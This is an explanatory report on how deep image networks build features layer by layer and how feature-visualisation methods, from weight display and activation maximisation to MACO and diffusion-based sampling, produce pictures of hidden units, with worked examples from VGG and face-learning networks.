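# Why deep networks learn fine-grained features, and what feature visualisation shows about their hidden layers

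## What do depth, parameters and features mean in an image network?

An image network is a computer program that takes the colour values of a picture's pixels and computes an answer, such as which animal or person the picture shows. It does this with layers of simple computing elements, where each layer works on the numbers that the previous layer produced. A network with many layers is called a deep network. Engineers choose the number of layers and how they connect, but training on example pictures determines what each layer responds to.

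Researchers tend to find that elements near the input of a trained image network respond to edges and simple textures, elements further in respond to more complex patterns, and elements near the output respond to parts of objects or whole objects. For networks that process faces, the usual illustration goes from edges to eyes and noses to complete faces. Explaining this progression, and asking whether bigger networks carry it further, requires several terms that people often confuse.

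### From one unit to a trained network

The smallest computing element is the neuron. As the textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* defines it, a neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a nonlinear activation function g:

output = g(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A common choice for g is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinearity like this, depth would be pointless, because three layers in a row would just multiply the input by three tables of weights. The product of those tables is another table, so a single layer could do the same job.

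Suppose a neuron takes in 3×3 greyscale pixels, with weights of −1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and +1 in the right, and a bias of zero. On a uniform patch, the left and right columns cancel and the sum is 0. If the left column is black (0) and the right column is white (1), the sum is 3. If the colours are swapped, the sum is −3, which ReLU turns into 0, so the neuron detects vertical edges that are brighter on the right.

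Such an edge can appear anywhere in a picture, so a convolutional network applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position. The filter's grid of outputs is called a channel, or feature map. A convolutional layer has many filters and therefore many channels, and each filter in the next layer takes input from all of these channels over a small square of positions. The word "unit" can mean one neuron (one filter at one position) or a whole channel (one filter at every position), as the textbook chapter *Learned Features* points out. The layers between the input image and the output are called hidden layers.

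Training sets the weights and biases, which usually begin as random numbers. The network processes a batch of labelled pictures, and a loss function measures how far its answers fall from the labels. An algorithm called backpropagation then works out how a slight change in each weight would change the loss, and each weight moves a small step in the direction that lowers it:

new w = w − η × ∂(loss)/∂w

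Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. This procedure is called gradient descent. In *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) introduced a family of networks known as VGG and trained them for 370,000 such steps, using 256 pictures for each step. The training set was 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. The labels gave only the class of each picture. If a unit halfway up such a network responds to eyes, it does so because the steps that lowered the loss happened to produce that response.

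### Parameters and depth come apart

A parameter is any number that training adjusts, mostly weights. For example, one VGG layer uses 3×3 filters to turn 256 channels into 512. Each of its 512 filters has 3×3×256 = 2,304 weights and one bias, so the layer has 512×2,305 = 1,180,160 parameters. Each output channel is a grid of 28×28 positions, so the layer has 28×28×512 = 401,408 neurons. If every neuron had its own weights instead of sharing its filter's weights, the layer would need about 925 million parameters.

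Depth is the number of layers that transform the image one after another. Width is the number of units in each layer, which for convolutional layers usually means channels. The parameter count is only loosely related to depth. Simonyan and Zisserman built versions of VGG with 11 to 19 layers, and the total rose only from 133 million to 144 million parameters. Most of these are in three fully connected layers near the output, in which every unit takes input from everything in the layer before. The first of these layers connects 7×7×512 numbers to 4,096 units, which requires about 103 million of the 138 million parameters in the 16-layer version.

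*Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) shows even more clearly that depth and number of parameters are separate properties, so a claim about one needs its own evidence. Its network, GoogLeNet, is 22 layers deep but has a twelfth as many parameters as the network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012, and it is far more accurate. The paper's layer-by-layer counts add up to about 6.8 million parameters, a twentieth of the figure for 16-layer VGG. VGG was more accurate when Simonyan and Zisserman compared single networks, so its extra parameters may have helped.

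### How much of the picture can a unit respond to?

The receptive field of a unit is the region of the input image that can affect it. With 3×3 filters that move one pixel at a time, a unit in the first layer depends on a square 3 pixels across. A unit in the second layer depends on a 3×3 block of first-layer positions, whose receptive fields overlap and together span 5 pixels. Each further layer adds one pixel on each side, so a unit in layer L has a receptive field 2L + 1 pixels across.

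Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give the general formula. If layer l has filters of width kₗ and a stride of sₗ, the stride being the number of positions the filter moves at each step, the receptive field of the last layer is

r = 1 + Σₗ (kₗ − 1) × (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₗ₋₁)

Pooling enlarges the receptive field quickly because the formula multiplies the strides. VGG's pooling layers keep only the largest value in each 2×2 block and move two positions at a time, which halves the grid's width and height. Each later layer then adds twice as many pixels to the field as it would without the pooling, and four times as many after two pooling layers. The table applies the formula to the 16-layer VGG, which takes 224×224-pixel images and ends each of its five stages with a pooling layer.

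| Stage | Convolutional layers so far | Field without pooling (pixels across) | Field with pooling (pixels across) | Output grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 112×112 |
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 16 | 56×56 |
| 3 | 7 | 15 | 44 | 28×28 |
| 4 | 10 | 21 | 100 | 14×14 |
| 5 | 13 | 27 | 212 | 7×7 |

Without pooling, each unit in the last of the 13 convolutional layers could respond only to a patch 27 pixels wide, which in a portrait might hold one eye. With pooling, the patch covers nearly the whole picture. In many later networks it is larger than the picture. Araujo and colleagues put it at 483 pixels wide for ResNet-50, a 50-layer network from 2015.

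These widths are upper limits. Pixels near the centre of the field can influence a unit through more paths than pixels at the edge. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that influence falls off from the centre roughly as a bell curve, and that the region with a real effect fills only a fraction of the theoretical field. A unit whose theoretical field covers a whole face may in practice depend mostly on the middle of it.

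The vision transformer, the main alternative to the convolutional network, is not built with this gradual widening. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut the image into square patches, typically 16×16 pixels, so a 224×224 image becomes a sequence of 196 patches. A trained linear step turns each patch into a list of numbers, and the network adds a second list that encodes the patch's position. The lists then pass through layers of self-attention, where each patch's list takes in a weighted average of information from all the patches, with weights that depend on how well the patches' contents match. Each layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel. Any patch can therefore affect any other from the first layer on, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some heads in the lowest layers draw on most of the image. Other heads in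 those layers draw mainly on nearby patches, and the average distance between patches that exchange information grows with depth, so the network learns something like the convolutional progression. Their three models have 12, 24 and 32 layers and 86, 307 and 632 million parameters. Width also grows with depth in this series, so comparing the models is a poor way to separate the effects of the two.

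### A feature can be a unit or a direction

A feature is a property of the input to which some part of the network responds. The simplest such part is a single unit. But a layer with 512 channels produces 512 numbers at each position, which can be treated as a point in a 512-dimensional space with one axis per unit. A direction in this space is a weighted combination of the axes, and its response is the corresponding weighted sum of the units' outputs. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on making pictures of what units respond to, adding a "black and white" unit to a "mosaic" unit gives a direction whose picture is a black-and-white mosaic.

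A feature need not correspond to a single unit, because the next layer computes weighted sums over all the channels. A network may even store more features than it has units by representing them as overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Still, individual units do seem to have some special status. *Learned Features* describes an experiment in which Bau, Zhou and colleagues replaced the 256 channels of one layer with 256 mixtures of those channels, chosen to keep the network's performance unchanged. Fewer of the mixtures than of the original channels matched a concept that people had labelled, so a network can tell things apart equally well even when fewer of its units match human concepts.

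### Two meanings of "fine-grained"

People use "fine-grained" both for small structures in an image, such as an edge or a wrinkle, and for telling apart very similar things, such as two people or two species of bird. This report calls the first "spatial detail" and the second "fine distinction".

Early layers have the finest spatial detail. In the table above, the first stage of VGG ends with a grid of 112×112 positions and the last with a grid of 7×7, in which neighbouring positions lie 32 pixels apart. Such a coarse grid is a problem for semantic segmentation, which requires labelling every pixel with the kind of object it belongs to. Long, Shelhamer and Darrell (2014), in *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, addressed this by combining "a deep, coarse layer", which carries information about what is in the picture, with "a shallow, fine layer", which carries information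 about appearance. The journal version (2016) calls the unmodified networks' output "dissatisfyingly coarse". Adding predictions from an earlier layer, with positions 16 pixels apart, restored finer detail.

Wei, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Fine-Grained Image Analysis with Deep Learning*, describe a separate research field whose goal is to recognise subordinate categories within a broader one, such as telling a Siberian husky from an Alaskan malamute rather than a dog from a bird. The task is hard because the categories differ only slightly, while pictures within one category vary greatly in pose, scale and rotation. Wei and colleagues treat face identification as the extreme case, in which every category is a single individual.

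The two senses are related in practice, because a fine distinction often depends on a small detail. Two seabirds may differ mainly in the colour of the bill. An early unit can respond to that patch of colour, but its receptive field is too small to show whether the patch belongs to a bill. A late unit can combine the colour with the shape of the head around it and respond wherever the bird is in the image, but it keeps only a rough record of where the bill was. Deeper layers can therefore be finer at most in the sense that they support fine distinctions, since the early layers are the ones that respond to spatial detail.

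### The common claim, and what in it needs testing

People often claim that the more layers and parameters a network has, the finer and more complex the things it can detect. Several publications make the part of this claim about depth. According to *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, "more layers capture more features at more levels of abstraction". In Scientific American's *Deep Learning Is the A.I. Breakthrough We've Been Waiting For* (December 2015), Gary Stix described software that picks out more abstract elements of a face at each layer until it can detect the whole face. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, still presents VGG as an example of the idea that a hierarchical representation of images needs many layers. Szegedy and colleagues called adding layers and units the most straightforward way to improve a network, but warned that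 when labelled examples are scarce, a larger network more easily overfits, meaning that it fits the peculiarities of its training pictures.

If a network's twelfth layer responds to more complex things than its second, it doesn't follow that a 50-layer network learns finer features than a 16-layer one. Testing that requires comparing networks, ideally ones that differ in only one respect. Simonyan and Zisserman came fairly close when they replaced each pair of 3×3 layers in a 13-layer VGG network with a single 5×5 layer, which kept the receptive field the same. The shallower network's top-1 error, the share of pictures for which its first answer is wrong, was 7% higher. More parameters can't explain the deeper network's advantage, because two 3×3 layers with C input and C output channels need 18C² weights, while one 5×5 layer needs 25C². But the experiment measured accuracy over 1,000 classes,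 only some of which are as alike as breeds of dog, so it is better evidence that depth helps in general than that it helps with fine distinctions.

A difference between networks can be attributed to size only if data, labels and resolution are also held constant. A larger network cannot recover a marking that the image is too coarse to show, and training with only the label "bird" does little directly to make a network distinguish species. Pictures of features also need checking. Many are made by activation maximisation, which adjusts an image step by step until a chosen unit responds as strongly as possible, and *Learned Features* warns that these pictures can create an illusion of understanding. An image that looks like an eye does not show whether the unit responds to eyes in ordinary photographs, or whether it also responds to other things.

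## How is a picture of a hidden feature made?

A hidden unit outputs a number, and beyond the first layer its weights multiply the outputs of other units rather than pixels. Neither is a picture, so researchers need a way to turn them into one. The simpler methods display something that already exists, such as a filter's weights or a photograph. The more complex ones compute a new image, which depends partly on the researcher's choices.

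### Displaying weights and photographs

A first-layer filter has one weight for each pixel and colour in a small patch, so its weights form a small colour image, with high weights bright and low weights dark. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus used such images to find a fault in the network that had won the 2012 ImageNet competition. Its first-layer filters covered very fine and very coarse patterns but little in between. Zeiler and Fergus narrowed the filters from 11 pixels to 7 and reduced the stride from 4 to 2, and the network became more accurate.

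In the second layer, each weight applies to a first-layer channel, but one can still draw a second-layer unit by adding up the first-layer filters, each multiplied by the weight connecting it to the unit. If a unit has large weights for a horizontal and a vertical edge, the sum looks like a corner. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, credit this method to Lee and colleagues, who found corner detectors with it, and point out two weaknesses. Someone has to decide how many filters to include, and the sum leaves out the nonlinear function between the layers. With ReLU, for example, an edge of the opposite brightness contributes nothing to the next layer, but the weighted sum includes it as a negative contribution.

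Collecting top-activating images avoids both problems. The researcher runs a whole dataset through the network and keeps the images, or the patches the size of the unit's receptive field, that produce the highest responses. The images are real, and together they can show variety that a single picture would hide. But they don't show which part of each image causes the response. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a unit that responds to a photograph of a lawn mower on grass, where the grass may or may not contribute to the response.

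### Projecting a response back to the pixels

Zeiler and Fergus addressed this problem with a "deconvnet", which runs the network's operations in reverse. It starts with a photograph that passes through the network in the usual way. At each pooling step, the program records which position in each block held the largest value. The researcher then picks one response in a hidden layer, sets all the others in that layer to zero, and works back down through three operations per layer:

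1. Unpooling puts each value back at the recorded position and fills the rest of the block with zeros. If the largest value in a 2×2 block was at the top right, the value goes to the top right.
2. The values pass through ReLU, as they did on the way up.
3. The layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally, spread each value over the positions below in proportion to the weights.

The final projection is an image that resembles a piece of the original photograph, in which the structures that contributed most to the response stand out. For each channel, Zeiler and Fergus showed nine projections next to the photograph patches they came from. For one channel, the patches seemed to have little in common, but the projections showed that it was responding to grass in the background.

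A projection explains a unit's response to one photograph. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) points out that the recorded positions come from that photograph, so the method does not directly show what the unit has learned. A picture of the feature itself would have to come from the network without a photograph to guide it.

### Activation maximisation

Erhan and colleagues saw no need to restrict the search for strong responses to images in a dataset. Their method, activation maximisation, searches among all possible images. It uses gradients much as training does, except that the weights stay fixed and the pixels change:

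1. Start from an image of random noise.
2. Run the image through the trained network and compute the chosen unit's response.
3. Use backpropagation to find how a slight change in each pixel would change that response.
4. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the response.
5. Apply a regulariser, an operation that steers the image towards looking natural, such as a slight blur.
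6. Repeat from step 2 until the response stops rising or a set number of steps is complete.

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, write steps 3 to 5 as a single update, in which η is the step size and r the regularising operation:

x ← r(x + η × ∂φ/∂x)

The usual way to state the goal of the search, as in John, Balasubramanian and Jawahar (2023), *Explaining Deep Face Algorithms through Visualization*, is

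x* = argmax φ(x) − λR(x)

Here x is an image, and "argmax" means that x* is the image that maximises the expression on the right. The first term, φ(x), is the response of the chosen unit, or of a direction across several units. R(x) is a penalty that grows as the image departs from some property of natural images, such as smoothness, and λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the response. If λ is zero and the search covers only the images in a dataset, x* is the top-activating image.

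The choice of φ affects the picture too. *Feature Visualization* describes maximising a neuron at a single position, a whole channel, or the sum of a layer's squared responses. The last produces the dreamlike images known as DeepDream. For an output class, the article recommends maximising the raw score rather than the probability computed from it, because the easiest way to raise a class's probability is often to lower the scores of other classes.

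### The simplest case

Activation maximisation has an exact solution for a linear unit, whose response is φ(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, or w·x for short. Doubling every pixel value doubles this response, so the search needs a limit on the size of the image. Let the image have length 1, where the length ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. Then

w·x = ‖w‖ × ‖x‖ × cos θ = ‖w‖ × cos θ

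where θ is the angle between the image and the weights, both treated as arrows in a space with one axis per pixel. The cosine is at most 1, which it reaches when the two arrows point the same way, so the answer is x* = w/‖w‖.

Take the 3×3 edge filter described earlier, with columns of −1, 0 and +1. Its six nonzero weights give ‖w‖ = √6, or about 2.45. The best image of length 1 therefore has −0.41 in the left column, 0 in the middle and +0.41 on the right, and produces a response of 2.45. Many networks first subtract the dataset's average from each pixel, so a negative pixel is darker than average. An image of the same length with only the right column lit produces a response of 1.73. Replacing the fixed length with a penalty λ‖x‖² gives x* = w/(2λ), the same picture with its contrast set by λ.

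For a first-layer unit, activation maximisation yields the same picture as displaying the weights. For a second-layer unit, Erhan and colleagues show that the gradient points roughly towards the weighted sum of filters as long as the first-layer units are not saturated, meaning that small changes in the image barely affect their output. Activation maximisation recomputes the gradient at each step, so unlike the weighted sum, it takes the nonlinear function into account.

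With more layers there is no exact solution, and the search may end at a local maximum, an image that no small change improves although a very different image might do better. Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starting images per unit in small three-layer networks. Most starts led to roughly the same picture for 28×28-pixel handwritten digits and 12×12-pixel patches of natural images, but not for 20×20-pixel patches. Most later work uses networks that take images more than 200 pixels wide, so a unit's picture is usually one of many that the method could have produced.

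### Why the raw result looks like noise

Without a regulariser, activation maximisation on a large network usually produces an image that looks like television static, even though the unit responds strongly to it. One reason is that images contain so many values, 150,528 in a 224×224 colour image. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and raising a typical value by 1 would change the response by only 0.01. Shifting every value by 0.01 in whichever direction increases the response then raises it by about 15, although the shift is nearly invisible. The objective doesn't require neighbouring pixels to shift together, so the changes need not form any shape. Adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them, exploit the same sensitivity.

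The meaningless images that can result consist mainly of high-frequency patterns, which change from light to dark within a few pixels. *Feature Visualization* attributes these patterns partly to pooling and to filters with a stride above 1. In the backward pass, both make the gradient larger at some positions than at their neighbours, which leaves a checkerboard pattern in the image.

Yosinski and colleagues tentatively suggest a further cause. In natural images, broad patterns have far more contrast than fine ones. In the networks they examined, the five first-layer edge filters for the broadest patterns had an average response of 90, while the five for the finest patterns averaged 5.4. A second-layer unit that draws on both kinds may need much larger weights for the fine patterns, and backpropagation multiplies the gradient by those weights.

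### What the regularisers add

Each remedy for the noise restricts the search to, or biases it towards, images with some property that natural images share. Part of the finished picture therefore comes from the remedy.

The simplest remedy multiplies all pixel values by a number slightly below 1 at every step, which keeps a few extreme pixels from dominating. Others reduce high frequencies, either by blurring the image every few steps or by adding a total variation penalty, which grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels. Both rely on neighbouring pixels being similar, which is true of most of a photograph but not of its edges, so they also suppress genuine edges and fine textures. A picture may therefore lack spatial detail because of the blur rather than the unit, which matters when judging how fine a network's features are.

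Yosinski and colleagues also zeroed the pixels that contributed least to the response, because they assumed a picture should show one main object on an empty background. They tried 300 random combinations of settings and kept four that complemented one another. The four sets of pictures for the "gorilla" class look quite different, even though they all come from the same unit. Some show broad, soft shapes, while others show only sparse outlines.

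With random transformations, the program shifts, scales or rotates the image slightly at each step before computing the response, so it in effect maximises the average response over many small changes. This discourages static, whose effect depends on the exact position of each pixel, and favours shapes such as eyes, which still produce a response after small changes. For most of its pictures, *Feature Visualization* used 2,560 steps, with shifts of up to 16 pixels, scaling of up to 5% and rotations of up to 5 degrees, followed by a second, smaller shift. The combination of a size penalty, total variation and random transformations is still in use. *SALVE* (2025) applies it to the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a few active features from a large dictionary.

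*Feature Visualization* also applies the steps to wave patterns instead of pixels. Any image is a sum of such waves, each with a frequency, a magnitude (its contrast) and a phase (its position). The article scales the waves so that all frequencies carry equal energy, and treats colours in a similar way using correlations measured in the training photographs. In principle the same images still maximise the response, but the search takes a different route and tends to reach smoother ones. The article does not settle whether this merely speeds up the search or also acts as a regulariser.

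### Using a learned image generator

Hand-written rules like these describe natural images only crudely. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues replaced them with a network G that had learned to turn a list of numbers, called a code, into a realistic image. The search adjusts the code y and leaves the generator fixed:

y* = argmax φ(G(y)) − λ‖y‖

The finished picture is G(y*). It looks far more like a photograph because every candidate comes from the generator, but it is harder to tell which details come from the network under study and which from the generator. Nguyen and colleagues' generator had learned to reconstruct images from the hidden layers of CaffeNet, an 8-layer network, and it worked best on networks of that design. The pictures were worse for GoogLeNet and a 50-layer ResNet, and poor for units that respond to human and animal faces, so a bad picture may be due to the generator.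 The researchers chose the settings that gave the best-looking images, and found no correlation between how recognisable a picture was and how strongly the unit responded to it.

A more recent version uses a diffusion model, which produces an image by removing noise in many steps. *DEXTER* (2025) searches for a text prompt that makes Stable Diffusion generate images that activate the chosen unit. This also assumes that words can describe the feature.

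### Units with several facets

Even a good picture may show only one of the things a unit responds to. *Feature Visualization* generates several pictures at once and adds a diversity term that rewards differences between them. For each picture, it computes a table G whose entry Gᵢⱼ is the product of the responses of channels i and j, summed over all positions. The table records which channels respond in the same places, which is a rough description of texture. The diversity term is

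C = −Σ cos(Gₐ, G_b), summed over all pairs of different pictures a and b

where the cosine is 1 for two tables with identical proportions. In one case, a single optimised picture suggested that a unit responded to the tops of dogs' heads, eyes included. The diverse set contained pictures without eyes, which pointed to fur texture instead. The top-activating images broadly agreed, and one of them was a spoon with a similar colour and texture. But the pressure to differ can also put unrelated things into the pictures, including eyes.

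In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) use real photographs to produce varied pictures. They sort the training images of a class into ten clusters, average the 15 images nearest each cluster's centre, and start a separate search from each average. For the "bell pepper" class, the searches produce a single red pepper on white, a group of red peppers, and green peppers on the plant, among others. The colours are more natural than in earlier pictures, presumably in part because each search starts from a blend of photographs.

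### Deeper networks and transformers

The methods in *Feature Visualization* worked well on GoogLeNet. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) found that these methods fail on later networks, such as large ResNets and vision transformers, no matter how many random transformations one adds. When they averaged the frequency spectra of 1,000 class pictures made from a vision transformer, the high frequencies had much more energy than in ImageNet photographs. They had not seen this with VGG.

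Their solution, MACO, fixes the magnitude of every wave at its average over ImageNet and lets the search change only the phases. If r stands for the average magnitudes, ϕ for the phases and F⁻¹ for the operation that adds the waves up into an image, the picture is

x* = F⁻¹(r × e^(iϕ*)), where ϕ* = argmax of the average of φ(τ(F⁻¹(r × e^(iϕ))))

The average is over random transformations τ, and MACO needs only two kinds, cropping and added noise. The search adjusts phase but cannot change how much energy each frequency gets, so high-frequency static cannot take over. Phase is also the part that matters most to human viewers. It determines where the light and dark parts of the waves line up, and so where edges and shapes appear.

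Fel and colleagues tested whether other networks would assign the pictures to the intended class. A VGG network did so for 90% of the MACO pictures made from a ResNet, compared with 20% of those made with the older method. For pictures made from a vision transformer, the figures were 50% and 30%, so transformers remain harder. When the researchers removed the cropping and noise in tests on another transformer, the class unit's response rose from about 5 to nearly 12, but the pictures looked less natural. The image that produces the strongest response is not the most natural-looking one, and the regulariser determines where between them the picture falls. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a unit may respond to something with an unnatural mix of frequencies, which MACO could not show.

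*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches the network's responses to a set of reference photographs instead of maximising a response. For a hidden unit, these photographs are its top-activating patches. The method records how strongly each channel in a few layers responds to them, then searches for an image whose responses have the same distribution. It compares the two distributions by sorting both lists of values and checking them entry by entry. An image with the same eye repeated twenty times would produce too many high values and score badly. To keep out background that often accompanies the feature, the method also weights each response by an estimate of how much it contributes to the chosen unit. The pictures are cleaner than MACO's, but they depend on the choice of photographs, so the method loses some of the independence from a dataset that activation maximisation was meant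 to provide.

### A distribution of images instead of one best image

An image made to maximise a feature's response is an unusual example of what the feature responds to. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 1,000 flips is all heads, but almost every actual sequence has about 600. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, found a similar difference when they used activation maximisation on a model that predicts brain activity from images. Their images for a brain area that responds to faces had face-like features, and the predicted response was about four times as strong as for a photograph of a real face.

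Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose describing a feature by a whole distribution of images. Let p(x) be the probability of an image x among natural images, and s(x) the feature's response to it. They look for a distribution q that stays as close as possible to p while its average response reaches a chosen level m. As their measure of distance they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over images drawn from q. The solution is

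q(x) = p(x) × exp(β × s(x)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and β depends on m. If β is 0.5 and two images are equally common in nature, but one produces a response of 14 and the other 10, the first is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely to appear. With β at zero the method draws ordinary images, and as β grows the images concentrate on those with the strongest response.

The same mathematics makes the assumptions in older methods explicit. Maximising s(x) − λR(x) is equivalent to finding the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(s(x)) × exp(−λR(x)). The second factor acts as p(x), so using a total variation penalty amounts to assuming that smooth images are more common in nature. That is roughly true, but the penalty also makes a blank image the most probable under p(x), because it is the smoothest.

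Zhou and colleagues draw images from q using a diffusion model that has learned what natural images look like. At each step of removing noise, the program estimates the finished image, computes the feature's response to it, and nudges the process in the direction that would raise the response. They compared this method with MACO on 100 features from DINOv3, an image model that Meta released in 2025. The images from both methods produced similar levels of response. Four human raters scored how clearly each set of four images conveyed a shared meaning, on a scale from 1 to 4, and gave the new method an average of 2.92 and MACO 1.92.

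This is a better-founded way to choose pictures, but it still relies on a learned model of natural images, as the 2016 image generator did. If something rarely appeared in the diffusion model's training images, the pictures are unlikely to contain it, even if the feature responds to it strongly. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss such cases. The method is also slower and needs more memory than activation maximisation.

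### Feature inversion answers a different question

Some published pictures that look like the products of activation maximisation come from feature inversion, which reconstructs a particular input from the network's response to it. The researcher runs a photograph x₀ through the network, records all the responses of one layer as a list Φ(x₀), and searches for an image that produces nearly the same list:

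x* = argmin ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x₀)‖² + λR(x)

"Argmin" means the image for which the expression is smallest. As in activation maximisation, the search follows gradients from a noisy starting image and needs a regulariser. But its target is a whole layer's response to one photograph, whereas activation maximisation usually targets a single unit without reference to a particular photograph. The details that survive in the reconstruction show what information the layer has kept about the photograph.

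A layer may keep much of the information in an image. *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (2015) trained a second network to reconstruct photographs from a layer's responses in one pass. This network recovered colours and rough outlines from the highest layers, and even from the predicted class probabilities. If a portrait reconstructed from a late layer has recognisable eyes, the layer's responses together carry information about the eyes, but the layer may have no single unit that responds to eyes in general.

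## What do the pictures show in networks that see faces?

Most pictures that show edges turning into eyes and noses, and then into whole faces, come from a handful of networks. The largest has more than 3,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. Some learned from photographs of faces and others from pictures of all kinds of things, and only some used labels in training. Very different networks can produce similar-looking pictures, so a picture means little unless we know the network's size and how it was trained.

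### Where the well-known figure comes from

The usual figure goes back to Lee, Grosse and colleagues' *Convolutional Deep Belief Networks for Scalable Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations* (2009). Separate panels in the paper show first-layer edges, second-layer units that look like eyes, noses and other facial parts, and third-layer units that look like whole faces. A journal version, *Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations with Convolutional Deep Belief Networks*, followed in 2011.

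A convolutional deep belief network learns without labels. Each layer learns to reproduce its own input, by repeating four steps:

1. Compute from the input v how likely each hidden unit is to switch on, and switch it on or off at random with that probability.
2. Run the same weights in reverse to turn the hidden units' states into a reconstruction v′.
3. Compute the hidden units' probabilities again, this time from v′.
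4. Change the weight between each input value and each unit by η × (v×h − v′×h′), where h and h′ are the unit's probabilities in steps 1 and 3.

The weights settle when the reconstructions have about the same statistics as the real inputs. An extra rule keeps each unit inactive most of the time, and without it the first layer did not learn edges. Once a layer is trained, its weights stay fixed and its outputs serve as training data for the next layer.

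The published filter sizes are enough to work out how large the network is. The table also gives each layer's receptive field, calculated with the formula from Araujo and colleagues.

| Layer | Filters | Weights | Receptive field (pixels across) | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 of 10×10 | 2,400 | 10 | Natural scenes |
| 2 | 40 of 10×10 over 24 channels | 96,000 | 39 | Up to 100 photographs of faces |
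| 3 | 24 of 14×14 over 40 channels | 188,160 | 120 | Up to 100 photographs of faces |

The total is 286,560 weights, plus a few biases. That is about a quarter of the parameters in the single VGG layer described earlier, and thousands of times fewer than a billion, so the figure is not evidence that facial parts and whole faces require a large network.

The second layer responds to eyes and noses because of its training images, not because of its position in the network. The upper two layers learned only from photographs of faces, so they had little else to represent. Lee and colleagues also trained a second layer on natural scenes, and many of its units responded to contours, corners, angles and the boundaries of surfaces. When they trained the upper layers on a mixture of faces, cars, motorbikes and aeroplanes, the second layer learned parts of these objects, some of them shared between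 categories, and the third layer's features were more specific to one kind of object.

Lee and colleagues drew the second-layer units as weighted sums of filters, using the method described earlier, and presumably drew the third-layer units the same way. The panels therefore show only roughly what makes a unit respond.

Lee and colleagues also tested the features on photographs. They trained three networks, on faces, motorbikes and cars, and measured how well each feature alone could tell these categories apart. For each threshold on a feature's activation, they calculated precision, the share of pictures above the threshold that show the category, and recall, the share of the category's pictures that are above the threshold. A feature's score is the area under the curve of precision against recall. A perfect feature scores 1, and a useless one scores about one third if the three categories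 are equally common.

| Layer | Faces | Motorbikes | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.87 |

Selectivity rises with depth in all three networks. But the biggest jump, from 0.39 to 0.86 for faces, is between a layer trained on natural scenes and a layer trained on faces, so depth alone can't explain it. The step from 0.86 to 0.95 is a fairer comparison, because both layers were trained on the same photographs. Telling a face from a motorbike is also a coarse distinction, and the scores don't measure how well a layer tells one person from another.

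Another experiment gives better evidence that the third layer represents how a face fits together. Lee and colleagues blanked out the left half of face photographs the network had not trained on. When information passed only upwards, the second-layer units on the blank side hardly responded. But connections in this kind of network work in both directions. After 20 rounds in which the third layer could also influence the second, the second layer's activity included a rough version of the missing half. The third layer had responded to the visible half and supplied parts that usually go with it.

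### A face unit learned from video frames

Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, pointed out that the photographs in Lee's experiment were aligned and all came from one chosen category, which is a degree of supervision. This could also affect the pictures of learned features, since even an average of aligned portraits looks like a face. Le and colleagues wanted to know whether a face detector would emerge from unsorted images.

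They took one colour frame, 200×200 pixels, from each of 10 million YouTube videos. To estimate how common faces were, they ran a conventional face detector on 100,000 patches from these frames, and it found faces in fewer than 3%. Their network had nine layers, in three stages that each applied filters, pooled the results and evened out the local contrast. It was an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input. Each stage minimised

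Σ [ ‖W₂W₁ᵀx − x‖² + λ Σⱼ √(ε + Hⱼ(W₁ᵀx)²) ], summed over all training inputs x

The weights W₁ turn the input into filter responses, and W₂ turns the responses back into an input, so the first term is the reconstruction error. In the second term, Hⱼ adds up the squared responses of a group of neighbouring filters, and ε is a small constant. This term is low when only a few groups respond to an image, and it tends to put similar filters in the same group. The group can then still respond to a pattern that shifts or changes slightly. Le and colleagues set λ to 0.1 and trained all three stages together on 1,000 machines for three days.

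The network had a billion parameters, while other large networks had around 10 million. Much of the difference arose because, unlike a convolutional network, it had separate weights for each position in the image, which greatly increases the count, as in the VGG example. The larger count therefore does not mean that it represented hundreds of times as many different patterns.

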